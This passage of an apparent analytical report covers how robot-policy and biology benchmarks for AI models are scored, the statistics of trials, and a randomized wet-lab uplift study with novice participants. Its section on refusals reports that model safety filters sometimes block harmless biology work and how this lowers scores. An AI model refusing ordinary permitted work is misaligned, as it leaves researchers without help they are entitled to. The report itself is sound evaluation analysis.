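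The policies did worst on unfamiliar instructions, where the best success rate was 1.7%, compared with 80% for the experts. They were also very sensitive to their surroundings. On a 100-point scale that gives partial credit, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA averaged 22 in standard scenes but only 1.6 when the background, lighting, clutter and objects changed.

RoboDojo's developers tested ten of the policies on real robots, not including Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA:

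| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | 95% interval for real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6.9% | 12.8% | 9–18% |
| InternVLA-A1 | 1.1% | 7.2% | 4–12% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 3.0% | 4.4% | 2–9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.2% | 3.9% | 2–8% |
| X-VLA | 6.5% | 3.3% | 2–7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1–5% |
| π0 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1–5% |
| StarVLA-α | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1–5% |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0–3% |
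| DM0 | under 0.1% | 0% | 0–2% |
| Expert teleoperators | 76.0% | 100% | |

The experts' perfect score shows that the arms and cameras are good enough for every task. But they had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data, so they set a much higher standard than the operators who folded shirts with unfamiliar arms in Physical Intelligence's test of π0.7.

The real tasks are not copies of the simulated ones, so the difference between the two columns of success rates doesn't measure a sim-to-real gap. InternVLA-A1 ranked 17th in simulation and second on real robots, but either the physical conditions or the different tasks could explain the change.

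Successes on the real robots were also spread unevenly across tasks. The ten policies succeeded 67 times in 1,800 attempts, and 33 of those successes came from stacking bowls. On six tasks, including plugging in a charger and putting the cap on a pen, no policy succeeded. The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on how many easy tasks the designers included. For example, π0.5 would have scored 10% without bowl stacking, and about 15% if the designers had added a second task of the same difficulty.

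### How many trials are enough

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which give the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If p is the observed success rate in n trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, which gives about 9% to 18%. On a single task, with two successes in ten trials, the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Ten trials can't reliably distinguish a policy that succeeds one time in ten from one that succeeds nearly half the time. The same goes for the middle of the table, where third, fourth and fifth places are separated by one success each.

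These intervals cover only RoboDojo's own 18 tasks. An estimate of how π0.5 would do on similar tasks must also account for chance in which tasks the designers chose. If the 18 were a random sample from a larger pool, the interval for π0.5 would widen to roughly 4% to 21%.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, work out how this affects the number of trials a comparison needs. In their benchmark, a computer generates random arrangements of an IKEA shelf, with different doors, drawers and objects. A laboratory can rebuild any arrangement from its code number, but developers don't know in advance which ones the test will use. If a robot attempts each of K scenes J times, the variance of its average success rate is

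(σ² + B/J) / K,

where σ² is how much the robot's true success rate varies from scene to scene, and B is the variance of a single attempt within a scene. More attempts per scene shrink only the second term. Even with endless repetition, the variance can't fall below σ²/K, so the only way past that limit is to use more scenes.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two robots, at the usual 5% significance level, each robot needs

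K ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ² + B/J) / δ²

scenes. Suppose both robots succeed about half the time, but some scenes are much harder than others, so that success rates vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then σ² is 0.09 and B is 0.16. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 390 scenes per robot with one attempt at each. Ten attempts at each scene reduce this only to about 166 scenes, and the number of attempts rises to 1,660.

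Testing both robots on the same scenes is much more efficient. If a scene that is hard for one robot is equally hard for the other, the variance in difficulty between scenes, σ², drops out of the comparison, and 250 attempts per robot are enough, whether on 250 scenes or 25. RoboArena gets much of this benefit by running each pair of policies in the same scene. However, Gläßer and colleagues point out that developers who know the shared scenes beforehand can tune their systems to them.

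Showing that a robot is reliable takes even more trials. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/f. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. At RoboDojo's pace, testing one policy on one task would take nearly six hours and 56 hours of robot time, respectively. Academic benchmarks are unlikely to include that many trials, so evidence of very high reliability will probably keep coming from companies that run their robots all day.

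### Two generations under one protocol

RoboDojo provides one of the few direct comparisons between an older policy and its successor. Physical Intelligence published π0 in October 2024 and π0.5 about six months later. RoboDojo trained both on the same demonstrations and tested them on the same tasks, robots and starting arrangements. Success on real robots rose from 1.7% to 12.8%, and the uncertainty intervals don't overlap. In simulation, where each policy had thousands of attempts, success rose from 1.5% to 6.9%.

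The newer policy, π0.5, also succeeded at a wider range of tasks. It succeeded at least once on 11 of the 18 tasks, while all three of π0's real successes came from stacking bowls. This comparison is better evidence of progress than two separate company announcements.

It is much weaker evidence about how fast progress is. The ECI uses a log-odds scale, so the relevant measure is the ratio of the two policies' odds of success, which was about nine on the real robots. But π0 succeeded only three times, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 29, even before allowing for the choice of tasks. The simulated results suggest a ratio of about five. Each policy was also trained only once for each kind of robot, and another run might have done better or worse. Both policies come from one company and are more than a year old, and comparing them can't show whether progress sped up or slowed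 down between π0.5 and π0.7.

### Why leaderboards don't add up to a trend

Measuring a trend requires many such comparisons in a row, which are hard to find on current leaderboards, partly because the tasks change. RoboDojo's developers plan to add humanoids, robot hands and touch sensing. RoboArena's volunteers invent new tasks every time, and Atreya and colleagues see it as an advantage that these tasks can get harder as policies improve. Harder tasks keep the comparisons informative, but average progress scores could stay flat while robots get much better.

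RoboArena's ratings are purely relative, so they can show improvement over time only if some old policies keep competing against new ones.

The results can also depend on who does the testing. RoboArena gives teams a credit for each comparison they run, which they can spend on having others test their policy. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often failed to finish the comparisons the server had assigned to them. The essay doesn't establish which ones they dropped, but even a modest bias towards dropping losses could distort the rankings. The comparisons are blind, though a team might recognise its own policy by how it moves. Suppose a team's policy is exactly as good as its rivals, and the team completes every comparison its policy wins but only half of those it loses. Its recorded win rate would be 67%, an advantage of about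 120 Elo points. The leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons.

One of the marked policies, from the Chinese startup Spirit AI, was close to first place on RoboArena when the essay appeared. On RoboDojo's real robots, Spirit v1.5 succeeded once in 180 attempts. Part of the gap may come from too few comparisons on RoboArena, and the two entries may have been different versions. The tasks also differ a great deal. RoboArena uses one arm, mostly for picking things up and putting them down, while RoboDojo uses two arms for longer jobs, and its results depend on how well someone has adapted each policy to those jobs. In another disagreement between tests, GR00T N1.7 slightly outperformed π0.5 on Hickok's real arm, but π0.5 had almost eight times as many successes on RoboDojo. Because results differ this much between tests, a new record on one leaderboard is weak evidence that the field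 as a whole has advanced.

RoboDojo's table omits many of the strongest systems, including π0.7, Sunday's ACT-2, and anything from Figure or Google DeepMind. Developers must release the trained policy and its code to get a verified place, and RoboDojo lists closed systems separately as unverified. This rule makes results reproducible, but it keeps out companies that don't want to release their policies. A table of open policies may therefore show when good methods became public, which could be well after companies first had them.

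The technical obstacle to independent testing is fairly small. Both RoboArena and RoboDojo can test a policy that runs on its developer's own computers, so a company wouldn't have to hand it over. Motivation may be the larger problem, since a company that has announced a 99% success rate has little to gain from publishing a 30% success rate on someone else's test.

### How 13% and 99% can both be true

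The choice of tasks partly explains why RoboDojo's best result on real hardware falls so far short of robots that pick goods in warehouses or fold laundry almost without failure. A company can spend months on one job that suits its robot, while RoboDojo's designers looked for tasks that would expose weaknesses. Even on these tasks, π0.5 stacked bowls successfully 60% of the time.

The amount of training also differs. RoboDojo provides about an hour of demonstrations for each task, compared with up to nine hours for most of Physical Intelligence's attempts at the Robot Olympics. The company's specialist policies also practised on the real task, which isn't possible with RoboDojo's demonstrations alone.

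Long tasks also make moderate ability look like almost none. If the steps are independent, a policy that gets each step right two times in three completes a five-step task 13% of the time. On RoboDojo, π0.5 averaged 22.9 points out of 100 with partial credit, well above its success rate. The developers describe policies that failed to line up a key and then tried to insert it anyway. In a commercial laundry, the business may still work if a robot can try again or a person occasionally steps in.

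The remaining explanation is that the companies' current systems are better than the ones RoboDojo tested. This is probably true to some extent, but only testing the companies' systems would show how much it matters. Training π0.7 on the same 100 demonstrations per task would help settle the question. If it scored close to 13%, the difference between RoboDojo's results and the companies' would come mostly from the tasks and the amount of preparation. If it scored 60%, the public tables would be badly out of date.

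### Rerunning old policies

Benchmark operators could measure a trend with little extra work by rerunning a few old policies whenever they test new ones. Suppose that in 2027 a new policy scores 45% on RoboDojo's real tasks, compared with 12.8% for π0.5 in 2026. If the operators also rerun π0.5, unchanged, and it now scores 25%, the test must have become easier, perhaps because the grippers, the lighting or the way people score the videos changed. The rerun would show that, in log-odds, about half of the apparent gain came from the easier test and half from the better policy.

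Rerunning three old policies would take about ten hours of robot time and would also link successive versions of a benchmark. If the designers replace some tasks, the scores of policies that have attempted both versions show how much harder the new one is, just as shared models connect different benchmarks in the ECI. The requirement to release trained policies helps a lot, because a company can change or withdraw a policy that it offers only over the internet. The method depends on keeping the same kind of robot working, because an old policy may fail on a new arm for reasons unrelated to its ability.

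Keeping the tasks fixed for years would give developers time to train specifically for them, as happened with LIBERO. To avoid this, the benchmark could use random scenes like those of Gläßer and colleagues, keeping the rules for generating them but drawing new scenes each year. Old and new policies would then run on the same scenes. Developers couldn't prepare for particular scenes, and differences in difficulty between scenes would largely cancel out.

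## Testing language models on biology questions and research tasks

Running a new test on an old language model usually takes a few hours and some money, so biology should have longer and more comparable series of scores than robotics. It has a few good series, but developers and evaluators often run the same test under different conditions. Scores also vary greatly with how much of a researcher's job the test includes.

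These are the main kinds of test, ordered from least to most like real research, each with an example:

| Kind of test | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which molecule carries amino acids to the ribosome? | Remember that it is transfer RNA |
| Protocol troubleshooting | Baker's yeast didn't grow overnight at 60 °C. What went wrong? | Notice that the temperature should be about 30 °C |
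| Literature and database work | In a study of fruit flies raised at three temperatures, which group had the longest wings? | Find the paper and read the right figure |
| Data analysis | Four of twelve cell samples have the same gene turned down. Which gene is it? | Process the raw sequencing data and compare the samples |
| Designing successive experiments | A simulated cell turns substance A into B, and B into C. Does C slow the first step? | Choose an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next |

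### Recall and the study of 27 models

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight benchmarks. These included the biology questions from GPQA and MMLU, parts of LAB-Bench (a 2024 set of practical research questions), and the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Each benchmark was run ten times.

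The best score more than quadrupled on the virology questions. It more than doubled on GPQA's biology questions and on the LAB-Bench questions about protocols and molecular cloning. Cloning means inserting a chosen stretch of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. By April 2025, the best models had scored above the expert baselines on the virology, GPQA and cloning questions without a search engine or any other tool. Asking a model to reason step by step made little difference, but models with built-in reasoning usually did better.

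The study took its baselines from the benchmarks' developers instead of testing people again, so "expert" means something different on each test. On the virology test, virologists answered questions in their own specialities, could search the internet, and averaged about 22%. The cloning baseline comes from LAB-Bench, whose developers now caution readers about their own human scores, as *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) points out.

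The study also rescaled each result as

(model's score − experts' score) / (1 − experts' score),

which is 0 for a model that matches the experts and 1 for a perfect score. OpenAI's o3 did about twice as well as the virologists. If experts score 22% and a model scores 44%, the rescaled result is only 0.28, so a model can be twice as good as the experts and still get most of the questions wrong.

This is one of the few biology comparisons that ran many generations of models through the same procedure. It is now mostly of historical interest because it stops in April 2025. By then, three of its eight benchmarks showed signs of saturation. Most of the questions tested knowledge rather than the ability to complete a piece of research.

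### Finding and fixing problems in protocols

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests knowledge that people usually pick up in the laboratory. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves. They had to change several steps significantly in any published procedure, so that a model could not have read it online. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a mistake and the failed result.

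Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold. Every model it tested scored lower, including o3, which did best. This is consistent with o3's result on the virology questions, because an 80th-percentile expert is a harder standard than an average one. With only 12 people, the threshold depends on the two or three who scored highest.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) based its questions on changes that scientists had made to published protocols when adapting them on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work. Its 149 tasks came from 96 protocols and covered areas such as protein purification, cell culture and microscopy. At least two reviewers with a relevant doctorate and three years' experience checked each task.

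A model receives the published protocol and a question in a scientist's everyday wording, and it can search the internet. Another model then marks the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Each point earns 0, 1 or 2 and has a weight, so the score is

Σ(weight × points earned) / Σ(weight × 2).

Suppose a rubric has three points with weights 3, 2 and 1, and each point is graded 2 for full coverage, 1 for partial coverage and 0 for none. An answer that fully covers the first, partly covers the second and misses the third scores (6 + 2 + 0)/12, or 67%. Following that answer might still ruin an experiment if the missing point was essential.

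Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten answers to each question would raise Opus 5's score to about 75%, but a scientist would have to recognise which answer was best. The models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at judging the most likely cause of a problem or the approach an expert would prefer. For example, Singhal describes models treating a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*

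No people took the test, so 59.2% can't be compared with an expert's score. Sivakumar and colleagues also chose difficult tasks, and a model that does poorly on them may still be useful for routine adjustments. The scores also don't show whether following a model's advice improves an experiment. Finding that out requires laboratory trials.

Benchling has a commercial interest in the results. It has more than 1,300 biotechnology companies as customers, and Singhal, its co-founder and president, ends the announcement by offering to help companies evaluate and improve their AI. He also argues that models could learn from tasks built from real experiments, which Benchling is unusually well placed to supply. A benchmark that reveals large weaknesses in current models supports his argument. The paper still describes its methods in enough detail to be useful, but an independent comparison with human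 experts would make the scores much more informative.

### What changed between LAB-Bench and LABBench2

Edison Scientific, a company building AI for research, released LABBench2 with collaborators in February 2026 because models were nearing the maximum score or outperforming people on parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues count 1,912 tasks in the new version. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In many tasks they also have to find the right paper, open a file or look up a DNA sequence, whereas LAB-Bench largely supplied this material. LABBench2 also adds questions about patents, clinical trials and the quality of evidence.

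The questions about figures and tables come in three versions. A model gets an image of the figure or table, or the whole paper, or nothing but the question. Edison Scientific's leaderboard shows how much this matters:

| Best score from any model | Image provided | Paper provided | Model must find the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 95% | 88% | 70% |
| Figures | 66% | 64% | 43% |

The best model on the leaderboard could therefore read tables with few errors, but it still had trouble finding the right table. It had plenty of room to improve at reading figures, even when it was given the image.

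Laurent and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 26% to 46% between LAB-Bench and LABBench2, depending on the model and type of task. They call these "differences in accuracy", which suggests percentage points, but they don't say so. A model that scored 80% on LAB-Bench would score 34% to 54% on LABBench2 if the falls are in percentage points, or about 43% to 59% if they are relative. Accuracy fell because the questions were harder, so a graph that joined scores from the two versions would wrongly suggest that the models had got worse at biology.

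GPT-5.2 led the leaderboard for Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* in August 2026, averaging 60.9% with tools such as web search and code execution, and 34.5% without them. Outside the figure and table questions, the best scores on individual parts ranged from 93% for finding information in clinical trials down to 45% for biological databases, 37% for papers' supplementary files and 36% for cloning. The newest model listed was Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so the leaderboard doesn't cover later models.

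Its average also gives each of 15 parts the same weight. Six of the parts test reading figures and tables. There are 14 cloning tasks and 400 sequence questions, so one cloning task affects the average as much as about 29 sequence questions. Averaging over questions instead would give a different result.

### Google's score of 86.2%

Gemini 3.8 Flash has a much higher LABBench2 score, 86.2%, in a table that Google published in September 2026 in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) reproduces the table, and the other five models in it score between 80.1% and 84.2%. The table specifies that models had no tools for a chart-reading test, but gives no information about tools for LABBench2.

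That omission matters because tools added 26 points to GPT-5.2's average on Edison Scientific's leaderboard. Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* also lets testers choose which parts of the benchmark to include, how to supply the files, and whether the model works alone, with search or with its own computer. If Google left out the hardest parts or supplied files that other testers made the models find, its scores would be higher for that reason alone.

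Even taking the best model's score on each part of the leaderboard would give an average of only 67%. Some of the rise to 86% is probably real, since Google tested newer models, but some could be contamination. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) announced the public release of the questions on 5 February, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training information ends, as March 2026. The model could therefore have seen the questions, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

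A trend line from 60.9% to 86.2% would mix all these possible causes. Google's scores are more useful for comparing the six models in its own table, assuming it tested them all the same way. There, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about four points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Analysing real data

Anthropic's BioMysteryBench uses real biological data with some of the accompanying information removed. In one problem, a model gets sequencing data from 12 samples. Researchers reduced the expression of one gene in four samples and of another gene in four others, and left the remaining four as controls. The model has to identify the two genes by matching millions of short stretches of sequence to known genes, counting the matches, and finding the genes with unusually low counts in each group.

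The original researchers recorded which genes they targeted, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the data. This is one of the better ways to grade answers to biology questions, but it works only when people already know the answer, and much of research is about things they don't know.

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) compares 30 models under the same limits of four hours and 200 turns per task, and averages each model's score over three runs. On 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, followed by four models between 79.3% and 79.6%. Vals AI's failure counts imply about 270 attempts per model, so only five successes separated first place from fifth. The order at the top could easily change in a rerun.

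Differences between generations are easier to see. OpenAI's Sol models rose from 71.1% for GPT-5.6 to 74.8% for GPT-6 and 79.6% for GPT-6.1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, scored 60.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September, scored 76.3%. This is fairly good evidence of rapid progress in analysing biological data, because one organisation ran the old and new models in the same way. However, the comparison covers less than a year, and the benchmark has room for only one or two more gains of that size.

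The same benchmark also shows how much scores can depend on who runs it. Up to five experts tried each problem. If at least one solved it, it counts as "human-solvable", and otherwise as "human-difficult". Google reported the two groups separately, while Vals AI combines them:

| Model | Human-solvable (Google) | Human-difficult (Google) | All tasks (Vals AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% | 49.4% | 79.3% |
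| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5% | 44.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8% | 56.5% | 62.2% |

The results for Opus 5 and Sol agree if about three quarters of the tasks are human-solvable. With that mix, Google's figures would put Gemini 3.8 Flash at about 81%, nearly 19 points higher than Vals AI measured. Google may have used better tools or let the model work longer, while Vals AI used each model's default effort setting. Safety filters could also have lowered the Vals AI score, since Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure.

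If Google's figures are right, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved more than half of the problems that every expert who tried them had failed to solve. This impressive result doesn't make the model a better biologist than those experts, because a model can try many standard analyses quickly, which is a large advantage when the answer is in the data.

*GeneBench-Pro* has 129 longer problems, mostly in genomics, in which the result of an analysis informs a scientific or medical decision. In OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, a doctoral student in human genetics suggests that models that do well could help researchers choose a method and explore their data, even if the models can't reliably complete an analysis alone.

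### Planning an experiment

Cloning is a clear example of how much the type of question affects a score. By April 2025, models had passed the expert baseline on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions. But the best model on Edison Scientific's leaderboard scored 36% on LABBench2's 14 cloning tasks, which require a complete plan.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), also from Benchling, then set 65 harder tasks. In 50 of them, the model has to plan how to make a particular plasmid, for example by replacing the gene for a green fluorescent protein with one for a red protein. It gets a list of available materials and writes its plan in a simple language with 42 laboratory operations. A simulator carries out the plan, which passes if it produces the right plasmid, separated from any unwanted products, even if the scientist who made the original chose a different route.

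The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 27.0% of attempts at these 50 tasks. Given ten attempts at each, it solved 36 of them at least once, so it had much of the necessary knowledge but applied it inconsistently. Many failed plans had the right overall idea but included one incompatible detail, such as two primers that wouldn't work at the same temperature. A multiple-choice question can test recall of the rule about primer temperatures, but writing a full plan also requires recognizing when that rule applies.

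In the other 15 tasks, the model has to decide what to build to answer a scientific question. In one, it must design a set of plasmids that shows whether ribosomes, which make proteins, continue past a stop signal. Of 39 sets that the models submitted, 38 had the first four plasmids right, but none included the fifth, a control for the possibility that ribosomes stop and then start again, even though several models mentioned this possibility in their written answers. On another task, which required the smallest useful set, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol designed eight plasmids every time when four would do.

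Across all 65 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6%, and the other seven systems scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last, although it had the highest LABBench2 score in Google's table. The two benchmarks test different skills, and their results cover different sets of models, but Gemini's contrasting ranks are a good reason not to treat any one score as a measure of ability in biology.

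BenchBench-Cloning still requires only a plan, but in research the result of one experiment usually determines the next. SciGym, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can work this way, using simulated biological systems such as the network of reactions in a cell. The model gets an incomplete description of the system and can run simulated experiments on the complete one. It chooses what to change, gets data on how the amount of each substance varies over time, and tries to work out which reactions are missing from the description.

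For example, if A turns into B and then C, and A disappears more slowly as C builds up, C might be slowing the first step, or the reaction might be slowing only because less A is left. The model could run the reaction again with the same starting amount of A and some C already present. If A then disappears more slowly from the beginning, C is probably slowing the first step.

More capable models did better on SciGym, but every model tested did worse as the simulated systems grew. Simulation makes this kind of test practical because an experiment takes seconds and the right answer is known exactly. But it also leaves out much of what makes real experiments difficult, such as enzymes that spoil and mislabelled tubes that produce unexpected results.

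### Why it is hard to mark biology answers

Unlike an answer in mathematics, a correct answer in biology may depend on the species, the type of cell or which paper someone read. In 2025, FutureHouse, the non-profit laboratory behind LAB-Bench, checked the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organisers later estimated an expert disagreement rate of about 18% for a similar group of questions. Some of the disputed answers are wrong, but experts reasonably disagree about others.

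Errors like these lower the highest meaningful score, as the faulty FrontierMath questions do. If 18% of the official answers are wrong, progress will seem to stop near 82% even if models are still improving, and a higher score would suggest that a model has learned the errors.

Even a carefully written reference answer can be too narrow. LABBench2 includes 150 questions based on systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a medical question. The model has to explain why a panel of experts excluded a particular study. If the panel excluded it because it had no control group, and the model answers that the patients were too old, both criticisms might be valid even though the model's answer doesn't match the panel's.

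Some developers avoid this problem by testing whether an answer works. For primer design, LABBench2 simulates a copying reaction with the model's primers, and BenchBench-Cloning similarly simulates whole plans. Simulation suits DNA sequences, whose behaviour follows fairly simple rules, but nobody has a simulator that can reliably predict whether cells will survive a change to a cell-culture protocol.

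For questions like that, developers usually need a rubric. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* pairs each of its tasks with a rubric written by experts. The best of five models, GPT-Rosalind, earned 57.6% of the available credit but passed only 36.1% of the tasks, and there were 171 tasks that no model passed. The gap comes from partial credit, as it did for robots that completed most steps of a task but not the last one. Anyone comparing two rubric scores needs to know whether each one measures credit earned or tasks passed.

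A language model usually marks the tests, because paying experts to read thousands of long answers would be very expensive. GPT-5.6 Terra marked every answer for BenchBench-Protocol and was also one of the nine models taking the test. A model may favour answers written in its own style. A comparison with another marker found no significant difference in scores, and a Claude model came first, so any favouritism was probably small. But two models could agree and still miss an error that an experienced biologist would notice.

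*BenchBench-Protocol* and *K-Bench*, which uses requests that scientists sent to an AI agent, both accept less certain marking in return for more realistic questions. *K-Bench* (2026) describes this as giving up "a clean reference key". That seems reasonable for finding out whether models are useful, but it is less suitable for measuring small changes from year to year, because a new marking model could change the scores even if the answers stayed the same.

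Contamination remains a risk for private questions when their source material is public, as with the clinical-genomics test built from published case reports. To reduce this risk, TroubleshootingBench uses altered procedures, and BenchBench-Protocol uses questions about changes that scientists made after publication. Both depend on scientists sharing unpublished work, which makes it harder to replace the questions regularly.

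### When a model refuses to answer

Developers train models to refuse some biology questions and add filters that block others, because the answers could help someone cause harm. These safeguards sometimes block harmless work too. Both BenchBench-Protocol and Vals AI's version of BioMysteryBench score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

If a model refuses a share r of the tasks and would succeed at a share s of all tasks without the filter, its expected score is

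(1 − r) × s,

assuming the refused tasks are no easier or harder than the others. Suppose one version of a model would solve 70% of the tasks and refuses 2%. It scores 68.6%. The next version would solve 78%, but has a stricter filter that blocks 15%, so it scores 66.3%. Its ability has improved by eight points while its score has fallen by about two.

A biologist choosing a model for everyday work should care about the score that includes refusals, because a blocked answer is no help. Someone estimating how fast AI is improving needs the score that excludes them. Refusals matter especially in biosecurity tests, where filters are likely to block the most questions and underestimating a model's ability could be dangerous.

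Evaluators can make this error much easier to correct by publishing the refusal rate. If a model scores 62% and refuses 10% of the tasks, its score without the filter must lie between 62% and 72%, however hard the refused tasks are. Developers can also test a version without the filter, but outsiders then have to trust the result.

Refusals alone could explain the gap between Google's and Vals AI's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash only if the model refused about 23% of the tasks. That rate seems high for ordinary data analysis, and Google DeepMind reports a low rate of unjustified refusals in its own tests. Differences in tools, time or effort settings therefore probably explain at least part of the gap.

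## What laboratory trials show about AI help in biology

AI models now answer many written questions about laboratory work better than experts do, but this doesn't show how much they help people carry out that work. Uplift is how much better people perform with AI help than without it. The largest public trial of uplift in a wet lab gave beginners models from mid-2025 and found no clear overall benefit. AI has produced more impressive results in laboratories where experienced scientists or robots did the physical work.

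### How a wet-lab trial works

To measure uplift, researchers recruit people with similar experience and assign them at random to work with or without AI. Everyone gets the same tasks, equipment and materials, and the researchers compare how many people in each group succeed. They assign people at random because those who choose to use AI might also be more capable.

Such trials are slow and their results are noisy. Cells take days to grow, so a mistake on Monday may not show until Friday, and then the person has to start again. Two people can follow the same protocol equally well and get different results because one had a weaker batch of cells. Some beginners are also better with their hands than others. This variation has nothing to do with AI, and averaging it out takes many participants.

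*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 participants and 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total, compared with a few hours for a written test of an AI model.

Companies also release new models before researchers can finish a trial. This one began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on day 28, with less than a third of the sessions left. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6.

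### The trial of 153 beginners

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that block some biology questions. The other 76 had internet access with language models blocked, including the AI summaries in search engines.

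Participants attempted five tasks: accurate pipetting, keeping human cells alive, cloning, producing a harmless virus that carries a gene into cells, and measuring RNA. Together the tasks represent skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, so the trial matters for biosecurity as well as ordinary research. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol. Two couriers collected their samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together, so the staff who measured them didn't know who had used AI.

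The main endpoint was completing three of the tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, at least one would give a P value this low about 10% of the time.

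The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people carry their progress from one step to the next, so a few capable participants could put their group ahead on a whole series of steps. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started even when they didn't finish.

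The models' weaknesses seem to have been clearest in cloning. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. An experienced biologist might have noticed these errors, but a beginner has little to check the answers against. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the other group and asked for the right ones about as often.

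Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. By the end, participants with AI rated its help lower than they had in the second week, while those without it had become more confident that it would have helped.

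### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the main sequence, so chance could easily hide a real effect. Suppose AI truly doubled the completion rate, from 6% to 12%. The probability that a trial detects such a difference is approximately

Φ((p₂ − p₁)/s − z), where s = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, n is the number of people in each group, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. With 76 people per group, s is 4.6 percentage points, so the true difference is 1.3 times the typical chance variation. A one-sided test at the 5% level has a z of 1.645, which gives a 36% probability of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues report about the same figure for a doubling of the odds. However, the exact test they used is stricter than this approximation when successes are rare, and it lowers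 the probability of detecting a true doubling to roughly a quarter.

Five people in the group without AI finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be significant. The trial would have needed about 280 people per group, nearly four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

The trial had less statistical power than the researchers had planned. Their pilot work suggested completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, says that the results surprised many experts. Both the completion rates and the effect of AI were lower than expected, and the low completion rates made the effect harder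 to measure.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners complete a task without AI, about 14% would complete it with AI, though anything from 7% to 26% is plausible. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

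### Other uplift studies and newer models

Earlier hands-on trials were much smaller or shorter. In one, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), ten beginners tried to get bacteria to make an insulin precursor. Those with AI did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

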